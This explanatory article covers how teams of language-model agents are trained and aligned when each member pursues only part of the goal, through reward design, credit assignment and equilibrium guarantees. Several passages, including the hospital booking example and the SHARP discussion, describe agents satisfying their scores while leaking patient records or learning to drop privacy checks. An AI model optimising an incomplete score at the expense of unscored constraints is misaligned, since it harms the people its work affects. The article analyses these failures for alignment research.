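# Aligning teams of AI agents whose members each pursue only part of the goal

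## Teams of specialised AI agents and the goals their members pursue

In a team of AI agents, several AI systems divide a task and combine their results. Most members of today's teams are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They usually specialise; for example, one plans the work, others write code or search documents, and another looks for errors. Such teams complicate alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend, because a team can fail its designer even when every member does its own part well. A team can also do what its designer wants without any member pursuing the whole goal.

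In a two-agent programming team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests, short pieces of code that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. The two go back and forth until the program and tests agree. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, trained such pairs, rewarding the coder when its program passed tests and the tester when a known-correct program passed the tests it had written. Suppose a hospital orders an appointment-booking system from such a pair. The hospital wants bookings that never collide, patient records that stay private, and code that its own staff can repair in two years. But the coder only has to write code that passes the tests, and the tester only has to write tests that correct code passes. Unless someone includes privacy in one of those jobs, both agents can do their jobs perfectly and still deliver a system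 that exposes patient records.

The full goal is everything the designer wants from the team, including constraints such as privacy and safety. G denotes the full goal when it is scored as a number. A member has a partial objective when its reward, its instructions or its view of the situation covers less than the full goal. A member's role is its lasting share of the work, which a designer can assign or which can develop in training.

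### Agents, rewards and training

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the textbook definition, which adds a purpose: an agent perceives its environment and acts on it to achieve its goals. An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a harness, the code that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls and keeps track of the work so far. Changing the prompt in the harness turns a coding agent into a testing agent without changing the model.

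A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It gives each possible action a probability, given what the agent has observed. In a language model, the policy lies in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a scoring procedure assigns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more probable. A model trained this way does not necessarily have the reward as its aim. If training rewards a model for passing tests, the model will tend to behave in ways that pass tests, but this leaves open what else it learns during training.

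Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, where the result of each agent's action depends on what the others do. The agents' rewards may be shared, opposed or partly overlapping. In a cooperative team, two kinds of reward matter most. A team reward is a single score that every member receives, based on the team's result. For the coder and the tester, it could be the share of a trusted set of tests that the finished program passes. A local reward depends on one member's own output or role.

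Much recent training of language models uses a group-relative method, best known as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, a procedure scores each attempt, and the algorithm reinforces those above the group's average and weakens those below it. For attempt k with reward R_k, the strength of the push, known as the advantage, is

A_k = (R_k − average reward of the group) / spread of the group's rewards

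where the spread is usually the standard deviation. If four programs pass 20%, 50%, 50% and 80% of the tests, the average is 50%. The last program becomes more probable, the first less so, and the middle two get no push either way. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate what reward to expect. Comparing attempts within a group makes that network unnecessary, and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, finds that this simplicity has made GRPO the default in most of the multi-agent papers the survey covers.

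The method can reinforce only differences that affect the score. Two booking systems that pass the same tests receive the same advantage, even if one of them leaves patient records unprotected.

Teams make the comparison harder, because it is fair only among attempts at an identical prompt. By the second round, the coder's prompt contains the first round's code and tests, which differ between runs, so the coder's attempts can no longer be compared across runs. Zhao and colleagues got around this by branching at every step. Each member made four attempts from the same point, the algorithm compared them, and the team continued from the best-scoring one.

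### Partial reward, partial instructions, partial view

A team member may pursue only part of the goal because of its training, its prompt, or what it observes, and any combination of these causes can occur in the same team.

A partial reward scores a member during training on only part of what the designer wants. The tester's local reward is an example, although Zhao and colleagues added a team reward to it. A partial reward is assigned to a role, and roles can share a model. In some of their runs, the coder and the tester had separate weights. In others, one set of weights played both roles and was trained on the rewards of both, and only the prompt indicated the current role.

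A member has partial instructions when its prompt describes only its own job. OpenAI recommends this for specialised agents in Codex, its coding product. It says the best ones are "narrow and opinionated", with one clear job and instructions that keep them from drifting into adjacent work. This is sensible advice for keeping a reviewer on task, but it could also lead the reviewer to ignore a privacy hole in the next module, because that is adjacent work too.

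Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built a team of one project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model but had different instructions. The manager divided each task into eight modules and gave one to each coder. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

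A member has a partial view when it lacks some of the relevant information. A narrow instruction can cause this even when the information is easy to get. Each of those nine agents had its own context (the text that a model has before it when it answers), and none could read another's reasoning. In the basic version, the coders also had no channel to one another. But they all shared a folder of files and could run commands, so any coder could have run the assembled program on patient data. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a coder that keeps to its module may never do this, and so may never see the program fail patients.

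The distinction affects what an experiment can show, since experiments tend to vary one of these things and hold the rest fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues changed prompts, messages and review arrangements but left the models' weights the same, so their results don't show how members would behave after training had rewarded each for its own part. Zhao and colleagues did change the rewards, but they measured success at games, planning, coding and mathematics, which gives no direct evidence about constraints that nobody scored. The remedies probably differ too. Adding a sentence to a prompt can broaden a partial instruction, but it does little for a member that lacks the information it needs, and it may or may not overcome a habit learned in training.

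### One score, many viewpoints

The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is the standard mathematical model of team members who share a score but see different things. A fixed set of agents faces a situation, called the state, which may not be fully visible to any of them. Each agent receives its own observation and picks an action. The state and the combined actions determine how probable each next state is. "Markov" means that earlier history affects these probabilities only through the present state. A single function of the state and the actions gives one reward, which all members share. The team's problem is to find policies, one for each member, that together maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

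*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) applies the model to teams with roles such as planner, coder, tester and reviewer. All members have the task brief, the work the team has accepted, the facts it has approved and a short log of changes. The design deliberately keeps each member's scratchpad, to-do list and working guesses private, because a wrong guess would clutter everyone's picture of the task. The team uses centralised training with decentralised execution, which means that a separate evaluating model reads the full transcript during training, but the members act on their own limited observations once the team is in use.

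A Dec-POMDP lets each member see only part of the situation but gives them all the same reward. When members have their own rewards, the fitting model is a Markov game, which has a separate reward function for each agent. Zhao and colleagues model their teams this way. The Dec-POMDP's shared reward also need not equal G. If the reward omits privacy, a team can maximise it and still expose the hospital's records. Zhang points out that the model also fixes the set of agents in advance, whereas some current systems create new members as the work goes on.

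### Roles by prompt, and coordinators over parallel agents

Frameworks such as MetaGPT and ChatDev divide software development into a sequence of roles, with each member starting from what the previous one produced, such as a design. In MetaGPT, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, a single model plays all the roles, and the prompt makes it an engineer at one step and a tester at another. Each role gets only part of the instructions and sees only part of the work, but all the roles share the same training. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), many multi-agent setups at the time relied on elaborate prompts, which was unlikely to last.

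In products of 2026, a coordinator typically directs members that work in parallel. The coordinator, also called the orchestrator, manager or planner, divides the task, assigns the parts and usually combines the results. Team sizes vary widely. OpenAI's service for developers gives every subagent its own context and by default lets six run at once beside the coordinator. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a command that splits a large code change among 5 to 30 subagents. For bigger jobs, Anthropic offers dynamic workflows, which run dozens to hundreds of agents, according to its *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. These workflows follow a plan in a script that the model writes for the task, instead of relying on a coordinator that decides turn by turn.

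Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a job of that size. The programmer Jarred Sumner used the feature to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents rewrote files in parallel, with two reviewers on each file. The work took eleven days from first commit to merge and produced roughly 750,000 lines of new code, which passed 99.8% of the existing tests. The reviewers in such a team are checkers (also called verifiers or critics), members whose role is to judge another member's work. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a similar arrangement, in which named agents share a message board and a verifier checks their work.

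Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, runs even larger teams. Its January 2026 version allowed up to 100 sub-agents, according to Zhang, and Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* gives the limit since April as 300, with over 4,000 tool calls per task. The company trained only the coordinator, rewarding it for the quality of the final result, for real parallel work and for completed sub-tasks, and did not change the sub-agents' weights. Each sub-agent keeps its own notes and reports only its key conclusions, so the coordinator has the whole task but sees only part of the work. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) cites a larger research system, Agensh, with 1,024 agents.

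Moonshot AI is unusual in disclosing what it trained. Zhang found that, as of May 2026, the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did not disclose whether reinforcement learning had shaped how their agents coordinate. Outsiders can learn about the agents' partial instructions and partial views from the documentation, but they have to guess about the rewards.

### Where alignment could lie

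Developers mostly evaluate alignment one agent at a time, in conversation with one user, as Srinivasan and colleagues observe. Carichon and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for groups, because the interaction between agents can itself pull some of them away from what people want. There are several places in a team where the hospital's demand for privacy could take hold, and a designer can use more than one of them:

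- Each member. A coder's own training could lead it to refuse to write code that exposes records, whatever its module and whatever its prompt leaves out.
- The rewards and rules. A score that drops when records leak, or a rule that blocks access to them, could steer members toward a safe program even if none of them has privacy as an aim.
- The coordinator. One member could hold the hospital's whole order, pass the privacy requirement on with every part, and test the assembled system against it.
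- The checkers. A reviewer could have the single job of looking for leaks, with the power to send work back.
- The people who oversee the whole. The developer or the hospital's staff could read the team's records, try out the result and stop the release.

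## Rewards that measure each member's contribution to the team

Rewards can align a team with the full goal only if a member that raises its own reward also raises G. Many sensible-looking rewards don't meet this condition. Suppose two agents each search one of two files. The first file holds information worth 10 and the second holds information worth 4, and G counts each file once, even if both agents search it. If the designer pays each agent the value of the file it searches, both choose the first file and G is 10. Splitting a file's value equally among the agents that search it doesn't help. Two agents on the first file get 5 each, and either would get only 4 by moving to the second, so both stay, even though G would rise to 14 if one moved.

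Under the equal split, the agents' rewards always add up to G, but that is not enough to make it safe. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, use rush-hour traffic to show why. If G is the sum of the drivers' interests in arriving quickly, anything that helps every driver raises G. But drivers choose separately, and the choice that is best for each can leave all of them stuck.

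### Moving with G, and seeing one's own effect

Wolpert and Tumer set two requirements for a member's reward. It should move in the same direction as G, a property they call factoredness. Write g_i for member i's reward, and let z and z′ be any two situations that differ only in what member i does. The reward is factored if

sign[g_i(z) − g_i(z′)] = sign[G(z) − G(z′)]

The equal split isn't factored, since moving to the second file raises G by 4 but lowers the agent's reward by 1. With a factored reward, one member's gain may still reduce another's reward, as long as G doesn't fall. If every member's reward is factored, every equilibrium is a local maximum of G, meaning no member could raise G by changing only its own behaviour.

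The member must also be able to see its own effect in the reward. Wolpert and Tumer call this learnability and define it as a ratio of signal to noise:

learnability = (average change in g_i when only member i acts differently) / (average change in g_i when only the others act differently)

A team reward is factored by definition, because every member receives G itself, but its learnability gets worse as the team grows. For example, a team might have a hundred pairs of file-searching agents, each pair with its own two files, and reward every agent with the total across all pairs. One agent's partner always takes the first file, so the agent adds 4 to the total by taking the second. If the other 99 pairs choose at random, their combined result has a standard deviation of about 41. The agent would have to try each file more than 800 times before the difference of 4 reached even twice its standard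 error.

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a team's rewards generally cannot be both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable. In a small example from Wolpert and Tumer, two members each choose a number, and G is the product of the two. A perfectly learnable reward would depend only on the member's own number. But whether raising that number increases G depends on the sign of the other number, so a reward that ignores the other number cannot be factored.

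### The difference reward

The difference reward comes close to meeting both requirements. It is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without the member:

D_i = G(all members) − G(all members except i)

Member i's action does not appear in the second term. If the member switches from action a to action b while the others hold still, that term cancels:

D_i(b) − D_i(a) = G(b) − G(a)

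The member's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as G does. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out that the same argument works for G minus any term that does not depend on the member's own move. The choice of term affects how easily the member can learn. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains that the subtraction leaves the signal unchanged but removes much of the background noise. With a hundred pairs of agents, the results of the other 99 pairs appear in both G and the subtracted term, so they cancel out. The agent gets 0 for the first file and 4 for the second, and needs to try each only once to learn which is better.

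The table gives an agent's reward in the original two-agent example when its partner is already searching the first file.

| Reward | Search the first file too | Move to the second file | Where the pair ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the file | 10 | 4 | Both on the first, G = 10 |
| Equal share of the file | 5 | 4 | Both on the first, G = 10 |
| Team reward | 10 | 14 | One on each, G = 14 |
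| Difference reward | 0 | 4 | One on each, G = 14 |

Once the agents have split up, the difference rewards are 14 − 4 = 10 for the agent on the first file and 14 − 10 = 4 for the other. If either agent joined its partner, its reward would drop to 0, so they stay apart. In other tasks, a team can get stuck at a bad equilibrium even with difference rewards, as the next section discusses.

Wolpert and Tumer compared three of these rewards in a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard crowding puzzle. Each week, 168 simulated agents each picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, and G was the sum of the nights' values. Each agent kept a running estimate of its reward for each night and favoured nights with higher estimates. When agents received an equal share of their night's value, the team did very badly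 and got worse as they learned. The team reward and the difference reward both led to the best possible result, but the team reward took longer. When only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. When all seven counted equally, it took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long.

The best result with seven equal nights puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the other. An agent that cared about its own evening would leave the crowded night for a quieter one. But a seventh visitor would slightly lower the value of a six-visitor night, so the difference reward for going there is negative.

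The subtraction must remove everything the member influenced, which is easy to get wrong. Wolpert and Tumer constructed a case in which a leader's choice of night also determined its two followers' choices. Suppose all three are worth 1 together on night 1 and nothing together on night 0, so the leader should choose night 1. If the calculation puts only the leader back on night 0 and leaves the followers on night 1, it scores a combination that can never occur, which the scoring formula might value at 3. The leader's reward for choosing correctly is then 1 − 3 = −2, while choosing night 0 earns it 0. In simulations with scores chosen to cause this error, the teams drifted towards the worst possible result. They recovered after a program estimated from attendance records which agents moved together and corrected the subtraction.

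### Averaging over actions or over teammates

Leaving a member out is only one possible comparison. An alternative, which *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* describes under the name Aristocrat utility, is to subtract the average of G over the actions the member could have taken. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a training method that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a comparison of this kind:

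1. During training, a critic, which is an additional network that sees the whole situation, learns to predict the team's total reward for any combination of actions.
2. The algorithm holds the other members' actions fixed and looks up the critic's prediction for every action member i could have taken. It averages these, weighting each by the probability that the member's policy gives it. This average is the counterfactual baseline.
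3. It subtracts the baseline from the prediction for the action the member actually took.

In symbols, where Q is the critic's prediction, s the situation, a_i the action member i took, a_−i the others' actions, and π_i(a′) the probability that member i takes action a′ given what it has observed:

A_i = Q(s, a_−i, a_i) − Σ_a′ π_i(a′) · Q(s, a_−i, a′)

If an agent's partner is on the first file and the agent is equally likely to choose either file, the baseline is the average of 10 and 14, which is 12. Choosing the first file gets −2 and choosing the second gets +2. The gap is again 4, the same as in G.

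This requires one prediction per available action, which takes little computation for a game character with a dozen moves. But a language model's action is a whole message, and *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can list all the alternatives to a message, only sample some. Errors in the critic's predictions also cause errors in the credit.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory and divide a team's score among its members. Let v(S) be the score that a group S would achieve by itself. Now let the members join one at a time, in some order, and record how much the score rises when member i joins. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders. For a team of n members, with |S| the size of a group S that does not include i:

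φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The calculation needs a score for every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each new member. Ten members form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and thirty form more than a billion. For a team of language models, scoring each group could require another run of the task. Difference rewards need only n + 1 scores, one for the full team and one for each team with a single member left out.

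Shapley values always add up to the team's score, which makes them attractive as a fair division. But as rewards, they can cause the same problem as the equal split. When both agents search the first file, whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. An agent that moved to the second file would get only 4, so if Shapley values were the only rewards, both agents would stay and G would be 10. The difference reward gives each agent 0 when both search the first file. This may seem unfair to an agent that has searched a valuable file, but it makes moving to the second file worthwhile.

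### Crediting workers and messages in language-model teams

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method for teams in which a planner divides a question into sub-tasks and workers search the web or run code. SHARP is named after Shapley values, but calculating them in full is intractable, so it in effect uses a difference reward. A final answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. To calculate a worker's credit, SHARP masks that worker's contribution and checks what the answer would have been. The worker gets 1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits. Each member's total reward gives equal weight to its credit and the team reward, and adds a small bonus for valid tool calls.

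With an 8-billion-parameter model in every role, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four question-answering benchmarks, against 30.8% for the best method that used a team reward without individual credit. On MuSiQue, a test of questions that need several steps, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 50.8%. It was 47.6% when only the planner received individual credit and 48.0% when only the workers did. These gains are modest. The MuSiQue test had 200 questions, so the improvement there amounts to seven or eight questions. Calculating the credit roughly doubled training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, although the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

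The credits also show that, after training, more than four in five worker calls left the result unchanged, while 13% helped and 4.4% did harm.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, also remove one agent at a time from a two-member team that first thinks and then solves. Their method often improved results on mathematics problems, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

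Removing a member has a drawback in teams that communicate, because later members then read something they would normally never see, such as an empty plan. Chen and colleagues prove that this can bias the credit, and that more runs do not reduce the bias. Removal measures the value of having the member at all, but training requires the value of the specific message compared with others the member might have written. The bias is the same for every message at a given point in the run, so it does not change their ranking. But it differs between points, so a planner's credit can't be compared with a solver's.

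Their own method, C3, replaces a message instead of deleting it. It takes a run's transcript up to that message, samples several alternative messages from the same member, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. The credit for an alternative is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives. Zhao and colleagues' branching continued only the best-scoring attempt. Zhang found that C3 was the only one of 84 works in the survey that explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for single messages.

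Chen and colleagues trained a team of two small models on mathematics, one writing a plan and the other the solution. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in the MATH500 test, compared with 74.5% for a team trained with one shared score per run and 69.3% for a team trained with a critic. C3 used ten messages per problem, two plans and four solutions for each plan, while eight independent runs would use sixteen. In a second comparison with a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3's advantage was much smaller. It improved on the untrained team by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the critic.

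C3's credit also agreed much better than the critic's with a reference that Chen and colleagues obtained by finishing the task sixteen times from each alternative. With only four continuations, C3 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The critic's correlation was 0.29, and two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other.

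The method works less well for long chains. Chen and colleagues checked whether two halves of the same data ranked the alternatives for the opening message in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. Even an unbiased estimate can be useless for training if it is this noisy. The correlation was so low in the ten-agent chain mainly because the choice of opening message made very little difference to the result. Longer chains also require more computation. Testing four alternatives with four continuations each at all ten points would take 160 partial reruns for every problem.

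C3 also needs a record of everything that affects the rest of the run. If an agent has sent an email or changed a live database, restoring the text does not undo that action, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Correcting a local objective

A designer can also tell agents how their changes affect one another's parts while they work, without retraining them. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, study teams in which each agent owns one part of a shared solution and has a local objective for it. They add a correction for what the local objective misses:

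correction = (change in the team's loss) − (change in the agent's local loss)

A loss is a score where lower is better, so here G is the loss with its sign reversed. If the correction is exact, the agent's corrected score changes by the same amount as the team's loss, just as a difference reward changes by the same amount as G.

In the main experiment, three agents, all running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, planned routes for nine robots on a grid. Each agent controlled three robots. The team's loss was the sum of the robots' arrival times plus 100 for every collision. An agent's local loss covered only its own robots and the collisions among them. The correction added collisions with other agents' robots once a verifier, a program that computes the exact loss of a plan, had reported them. The agent's prompt then showed the other robot's route, and the system counted the collision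 when scoring the agent's proposals. In one run, an agent moved a robot to another route with the same arrival time. The move left the agent's local loss unchanged but avoided a collision with another agent's robot, which cut the team's loss from 244 to 144, the best possible value.

The team delivered every robot without a collision in all 40 runs with corrections, but in only 2 of 20 runs without them. On the first of the two maps, the uncorrected teams delivered every robot by a short route but had one to five collisions. In six of the ten runs there, each agent's plan was already perfect by its own local objective, so no agent had a reason to change its plan. A single agent that controlled all nine robots was safe in 39 of 40 runs, so the task did not require a team, although the corrected team's routes were better on average.

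Ilin and Richtárik also prove a bound on how fast such a team improves. If the gap is the difference between the team's loss and the best possible loss, then after K rounds

expected gap ≤ (1 − α)^K · (initial gap) + (B/α) · [1 − (1 − α)^K], with α = μq/κ

Here μ measures how much of the remaining gap the agents could close by changing single parts, and q is the fraction of the available improvement that their searches find. The coordinator sorts the parts into κ groups so that parts in the same group cannot interfere, and accepts changes from one group per round. B comes from errors in the corrections. If the corrections are exact, B is zero and the expected gap shrinks towards zero. Otherwise the bound levels off at B/α, and giving each agent more time to search its own part cannot remove that floor. Real teams can do better than the theorem guarantees.

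Both the correction and the difference reward assume that the other members don't change their actions. If two agents are on the first file and both move to the second to gain 4, G falls from 10 to 4. The same thing happened with the robots. When the coordinator merged all the agents' changes without checking them, the plan got worse in 32 of 185 rounds on the first map. Checking every combination of the three proposals and accepting the best one avoided this and cut search time by about 30% compared with accepting one agent's change per round.

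### What the score for G leaves out

All these methods start from a score for G. Wolpert and Tumer assume the designer supplies one. Chen and colleagues describe C3's credit as exact for the final reward it is given, and Ilin and Richtárik's method requires a verifier that can score any proposed solution. Anything the score omits is therefore also missing from every member's reward.

If the hospital's tests ignore privacy, none of these methods gives credit to a message that persuades the coder to protect patient records, however accurately it calculates credit. The robots avoided one another because the loss added 100 for each collision. Without that penalty, the team's loss would have been the sum of arrival times, the exact correction would have been zero for every agent, and the robots would have had no reason to keep apart.

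More accurate credit could even make things worse when the score omits a constraint the designer cares about. *Who Deserves the Reward?* attributes SHARP's token savings to the model learning to drop calls that contribute little. If the score ignored privacy, calls to a worker that looks for privacy leaks would count as contributing little, and the model could learn to drop them. This is an inference, since none of these experiments included such an omission.

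In one of the paper's examples, a worker is blamed for a correct report because of how the answer was scored. The question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties did not yet exist. The team answered accordingly and was marked wrong. With the worker's report masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican" and was marked correct. The paper presents this as an example of a harmful worker, and SHARP would train the model to produce fewer such reports.

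A designer can fix some omissions by adding to the score. The hospital could include a test that tries to open patient records without permission and subtracts points if it succeeds. Credit assignment would pass the penalty to whichever member caused the leak. This works for leaks the test can detect, but the hospital also wanted code that its own staff could still repair in two years, and no test at the end of a training run can measure that directly.

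## Where a team settles when each member pursues its own reward

A team can stop improving well short of the best result even when the score for G leaves nothing out and every member's reward moves with it. Members that adjust their behaviour one at a time may settle at an equilibrium, a combination of behaviours in which no member can gain by changing only its own. A team can have several equilibria, and some can be much worse for G than others, so a designer choosing a reward rule needs to know how bad the worst one can be.

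### Why step-by-step improvement ends

Some rewards never let a team settle. If one agent gains by searching the same file as its partner, and the partner gains by searching a different one, they can chase each other forever. This can't happen in a potential game, which Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, defines as a game in which a single function φ tracks every member's gain from changing its own choice. Whenever one member switches and the others hold still,

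(member's reward after) − (member's reward before) = φ(after) − φ(before)

The same φ has to work for every member. Suppose the members take turns, and each switches only if switching raises its own reward. Every switch then raises φ, so the team can never return to a combination it has left. The number of combinations is finite, so the switching has to stop, and it stops only when no member can gain by switching.

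Difference rewards always produce a potential game in which φ is G itself, because when a member changes its action, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as G does. Splitting a file's value equally among the agents searching it also produces a potential game, but with a different φ. Each file adds its value times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) to φ, with one term for each agent searching it. In the earlier example of two agents and two files worth 10 and 4, φ is 10 + 5 = 15 with both agents on the first file and 10 + 4 = 14 with one agent on each. The agents therefore settle on the first file together, even though G is lower there.

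The proof doesn't show that a team settles quickly. A hundred agents with a hundred options each have 100^100 possible combinations, and in some potential games a team could pass through nearly all of them before settling. Paccagnan cites a much smaller bound for agents that each choose a single site and always move to their best option. They need at most n²m moves, where n is the number of agents and m is the number of sites, which is a million moves for a hundred agents and a hundred sites.

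### A bad equilibrium with three sites

Suppose sites r1 and r2 are worth 1 each and r3 is worth 0. Agent 1 can choose r1 or r2, and agent 2 can choose r1 or r3. G is the total value of the sites that at least one agent covers. G is highest, at 2, when agent 1 chooses r2 and agent 2 chooses r1.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | G | Difference rewards (agent 1, agent 2) | Equal shares (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
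| r1 | r1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| r1 | r3 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| r2 | r1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| r2 | r3 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Under difference rewards, the pair can get stuck with agent 1 on r1 and agent 2 on r3. Agent 1 would get a reward of 1 on either of its sites, so it has no reason to move. Agent 2 would add nothing by joining agent 1 on r1, so it has no reason to move either, and G stays at 1. Giving both agents G as their reward doesn't help, since neither can raise G by moving alone.

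This also happens without ties. If r2 is worth 0.99 and r3 is worth 0.01, each agent would strictly lose by moving, so the pair stays at a G of 1.01 when 1.99 is possible.

With equal shares, the original pair reaches the best outcome. Agent 2 gets nothing on r3 and would get half of r1, so it moves to r1. This move doesn't increase G, but it cuts agent 1's reward to a half, so agent 1 moves to r2.

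The price of anarchy is G at the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable G, so 1 is the best possible value. In the three-site case it is 1/2 under difference rewards and 1 under equal shares. With the two files, it is 1 under difference rewards and 10/14, or about 0.71, under equal shares. Neither rule is always better, because equal shares reward agents for crowding together, which wastes effort on the files but draws agent 1 away from r1 in the three-site case.

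### Guarantees for covering problems

Both examples are covering problems, in which G counts the value of each covered site once, however many agents are there. Researchers have worked out the lowest price of anarchy that each rule can have across all such problems. This number is a guarantee for a designer who has to fix the rule before knowing the agents, the sites or their values. It rests on three assumptions:

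- An agent's reward depends only on the values of the sites it chooses and the number of agents at each.
- Every agent can take account of all the others at its sites.
- The team actually reaches an equilibrium, and one in which each agent makes a definite choice instead of choosing at random.

Difference rewards and equal shares both guarantee half of the best possible G. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden point out in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (2017) that rewarding every agent with G itself also guarantees only half. The best rule, which Martin Gairing published in 2009, guarantees a fraction of 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more, even if it controls every agent centrally, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

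Gairing's rule gives each agent at a shared site some reward, but less than an equal share of its value. The table shows the fraction of a site's value that each agent there receives, followed by the guarantees for teams of any size.

| Agents at the site | Difference reward | Equal share | Gairing's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.180 |
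| **Worst equilibrium, guaranteed share of the best G** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.632 |
| **Best equilibrium, guaranteed share of the best G** | 1 | 1/2 | 0.632 |

Under difference rewards, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, so a team at least has a chance of settling there. The last row shows that this isn't always true under Gairing's rule. Two agents on the file worth 10 would receive 4.18 each, more than the 4 that either could get by moving, so they stay together and G is 10. Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that if a rule uses only local information and guarantees more than 1/2 at the worst equilibrium, then in some problems the best outcome is not an equilibrium.

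Giving agents a little more information removes the trade-off. In the improved scheme, each agent compares the value of the best site among its own options that no other agent covers with the value of the best uncovered site the team could reach if agents displaced one another in a chain. If the first value is at least as high, the agent gets a difference reward. Otherwise, it gets Gairing's reward. In the three-site case, agent 2 on r3 can see that displacing agent 1 would open up r2, so Gairing's rule applies and gives it 0.418 for moving. In the two-file case, both agents have the free file among their own options, so difference rewards apply and one of them moves there. The scheme guarantees 0.632 at the worst equilibrium and still keeps the best outcome as an equilibrium.

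### Choosing the reward rule by linear programme

Gairing's rule is for covering problems, but a second agent at a site often adds something. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, showed how to compute the best rule for a wide class of scores that add up site by site. The difficulty is that a guarantee has to hold for infinitely many possible problems. They reduce these to a manageable list in four steps:

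1. In any problem, keep only two options for each agent, its choice at the worst equilibrium and its choice in the best outcome. Deleting the rest doesn't change the price of anarchy.
2. Rescale the sites' values so that G is 1 at the equilibrium. The worst problem is now the one with the highest achievable G.
3. Replace the agents' separate equilibrium conditions with their sum. This is a looser requirement, but they prove that it gives the same answer.
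4. Describe each site by three counts. Let a be the number of agents that use it only at the equilibrium, b the number that use it only in the best outcome, and x the number that use it in both. Two problems with the same total value in each type of site are now equivalent.

The unknowns are now the amounts of value in each type of site, and everything else is a sum of these amounts with fixed multipliers. This makes the search a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. A standard transformation then lets the same programme choose the reward rule as well. Let w(j) be what a site worth 1 adds to G when j agents are there, and let f(j) be the reward that each of them gets. The programme looks for the rule f that allows the smallest number μ for which every type of site satisfies

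w(b + x) + a·f(a + x) − b·f(a + x + 1) ≤ μ·w(a + x)

The guarantee is 1/μ. At the equilibrium, an agent at the site gets f(a + x), and a newcomer would get f(a + x + 1) by joining. For a team of 100 agents, the calculation has 101 unknowns and about 20,000 conditions, which a computer can handle easily.

The smallest covering case can be solved by hand. If no more than two agents can use any site, the only thing to choose is s, the fraction of a site's value that each of two agents gets. A formula from Ramaswamy and colleagues gives

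guarantee = 1 / (1 + the larger of 1 − s and s)

The 1 − s comes from problems like the three sites, where agents avoid a site because another agent is already there. The s comes from problems like the two files, where agents crowd together. The best compromise is s = 1/2, which guarantees 2/3, so the equal share is the best rule for pairs. In larger groups, the equal share rewards crowding too much, and its guarantee falls towards 1/2.

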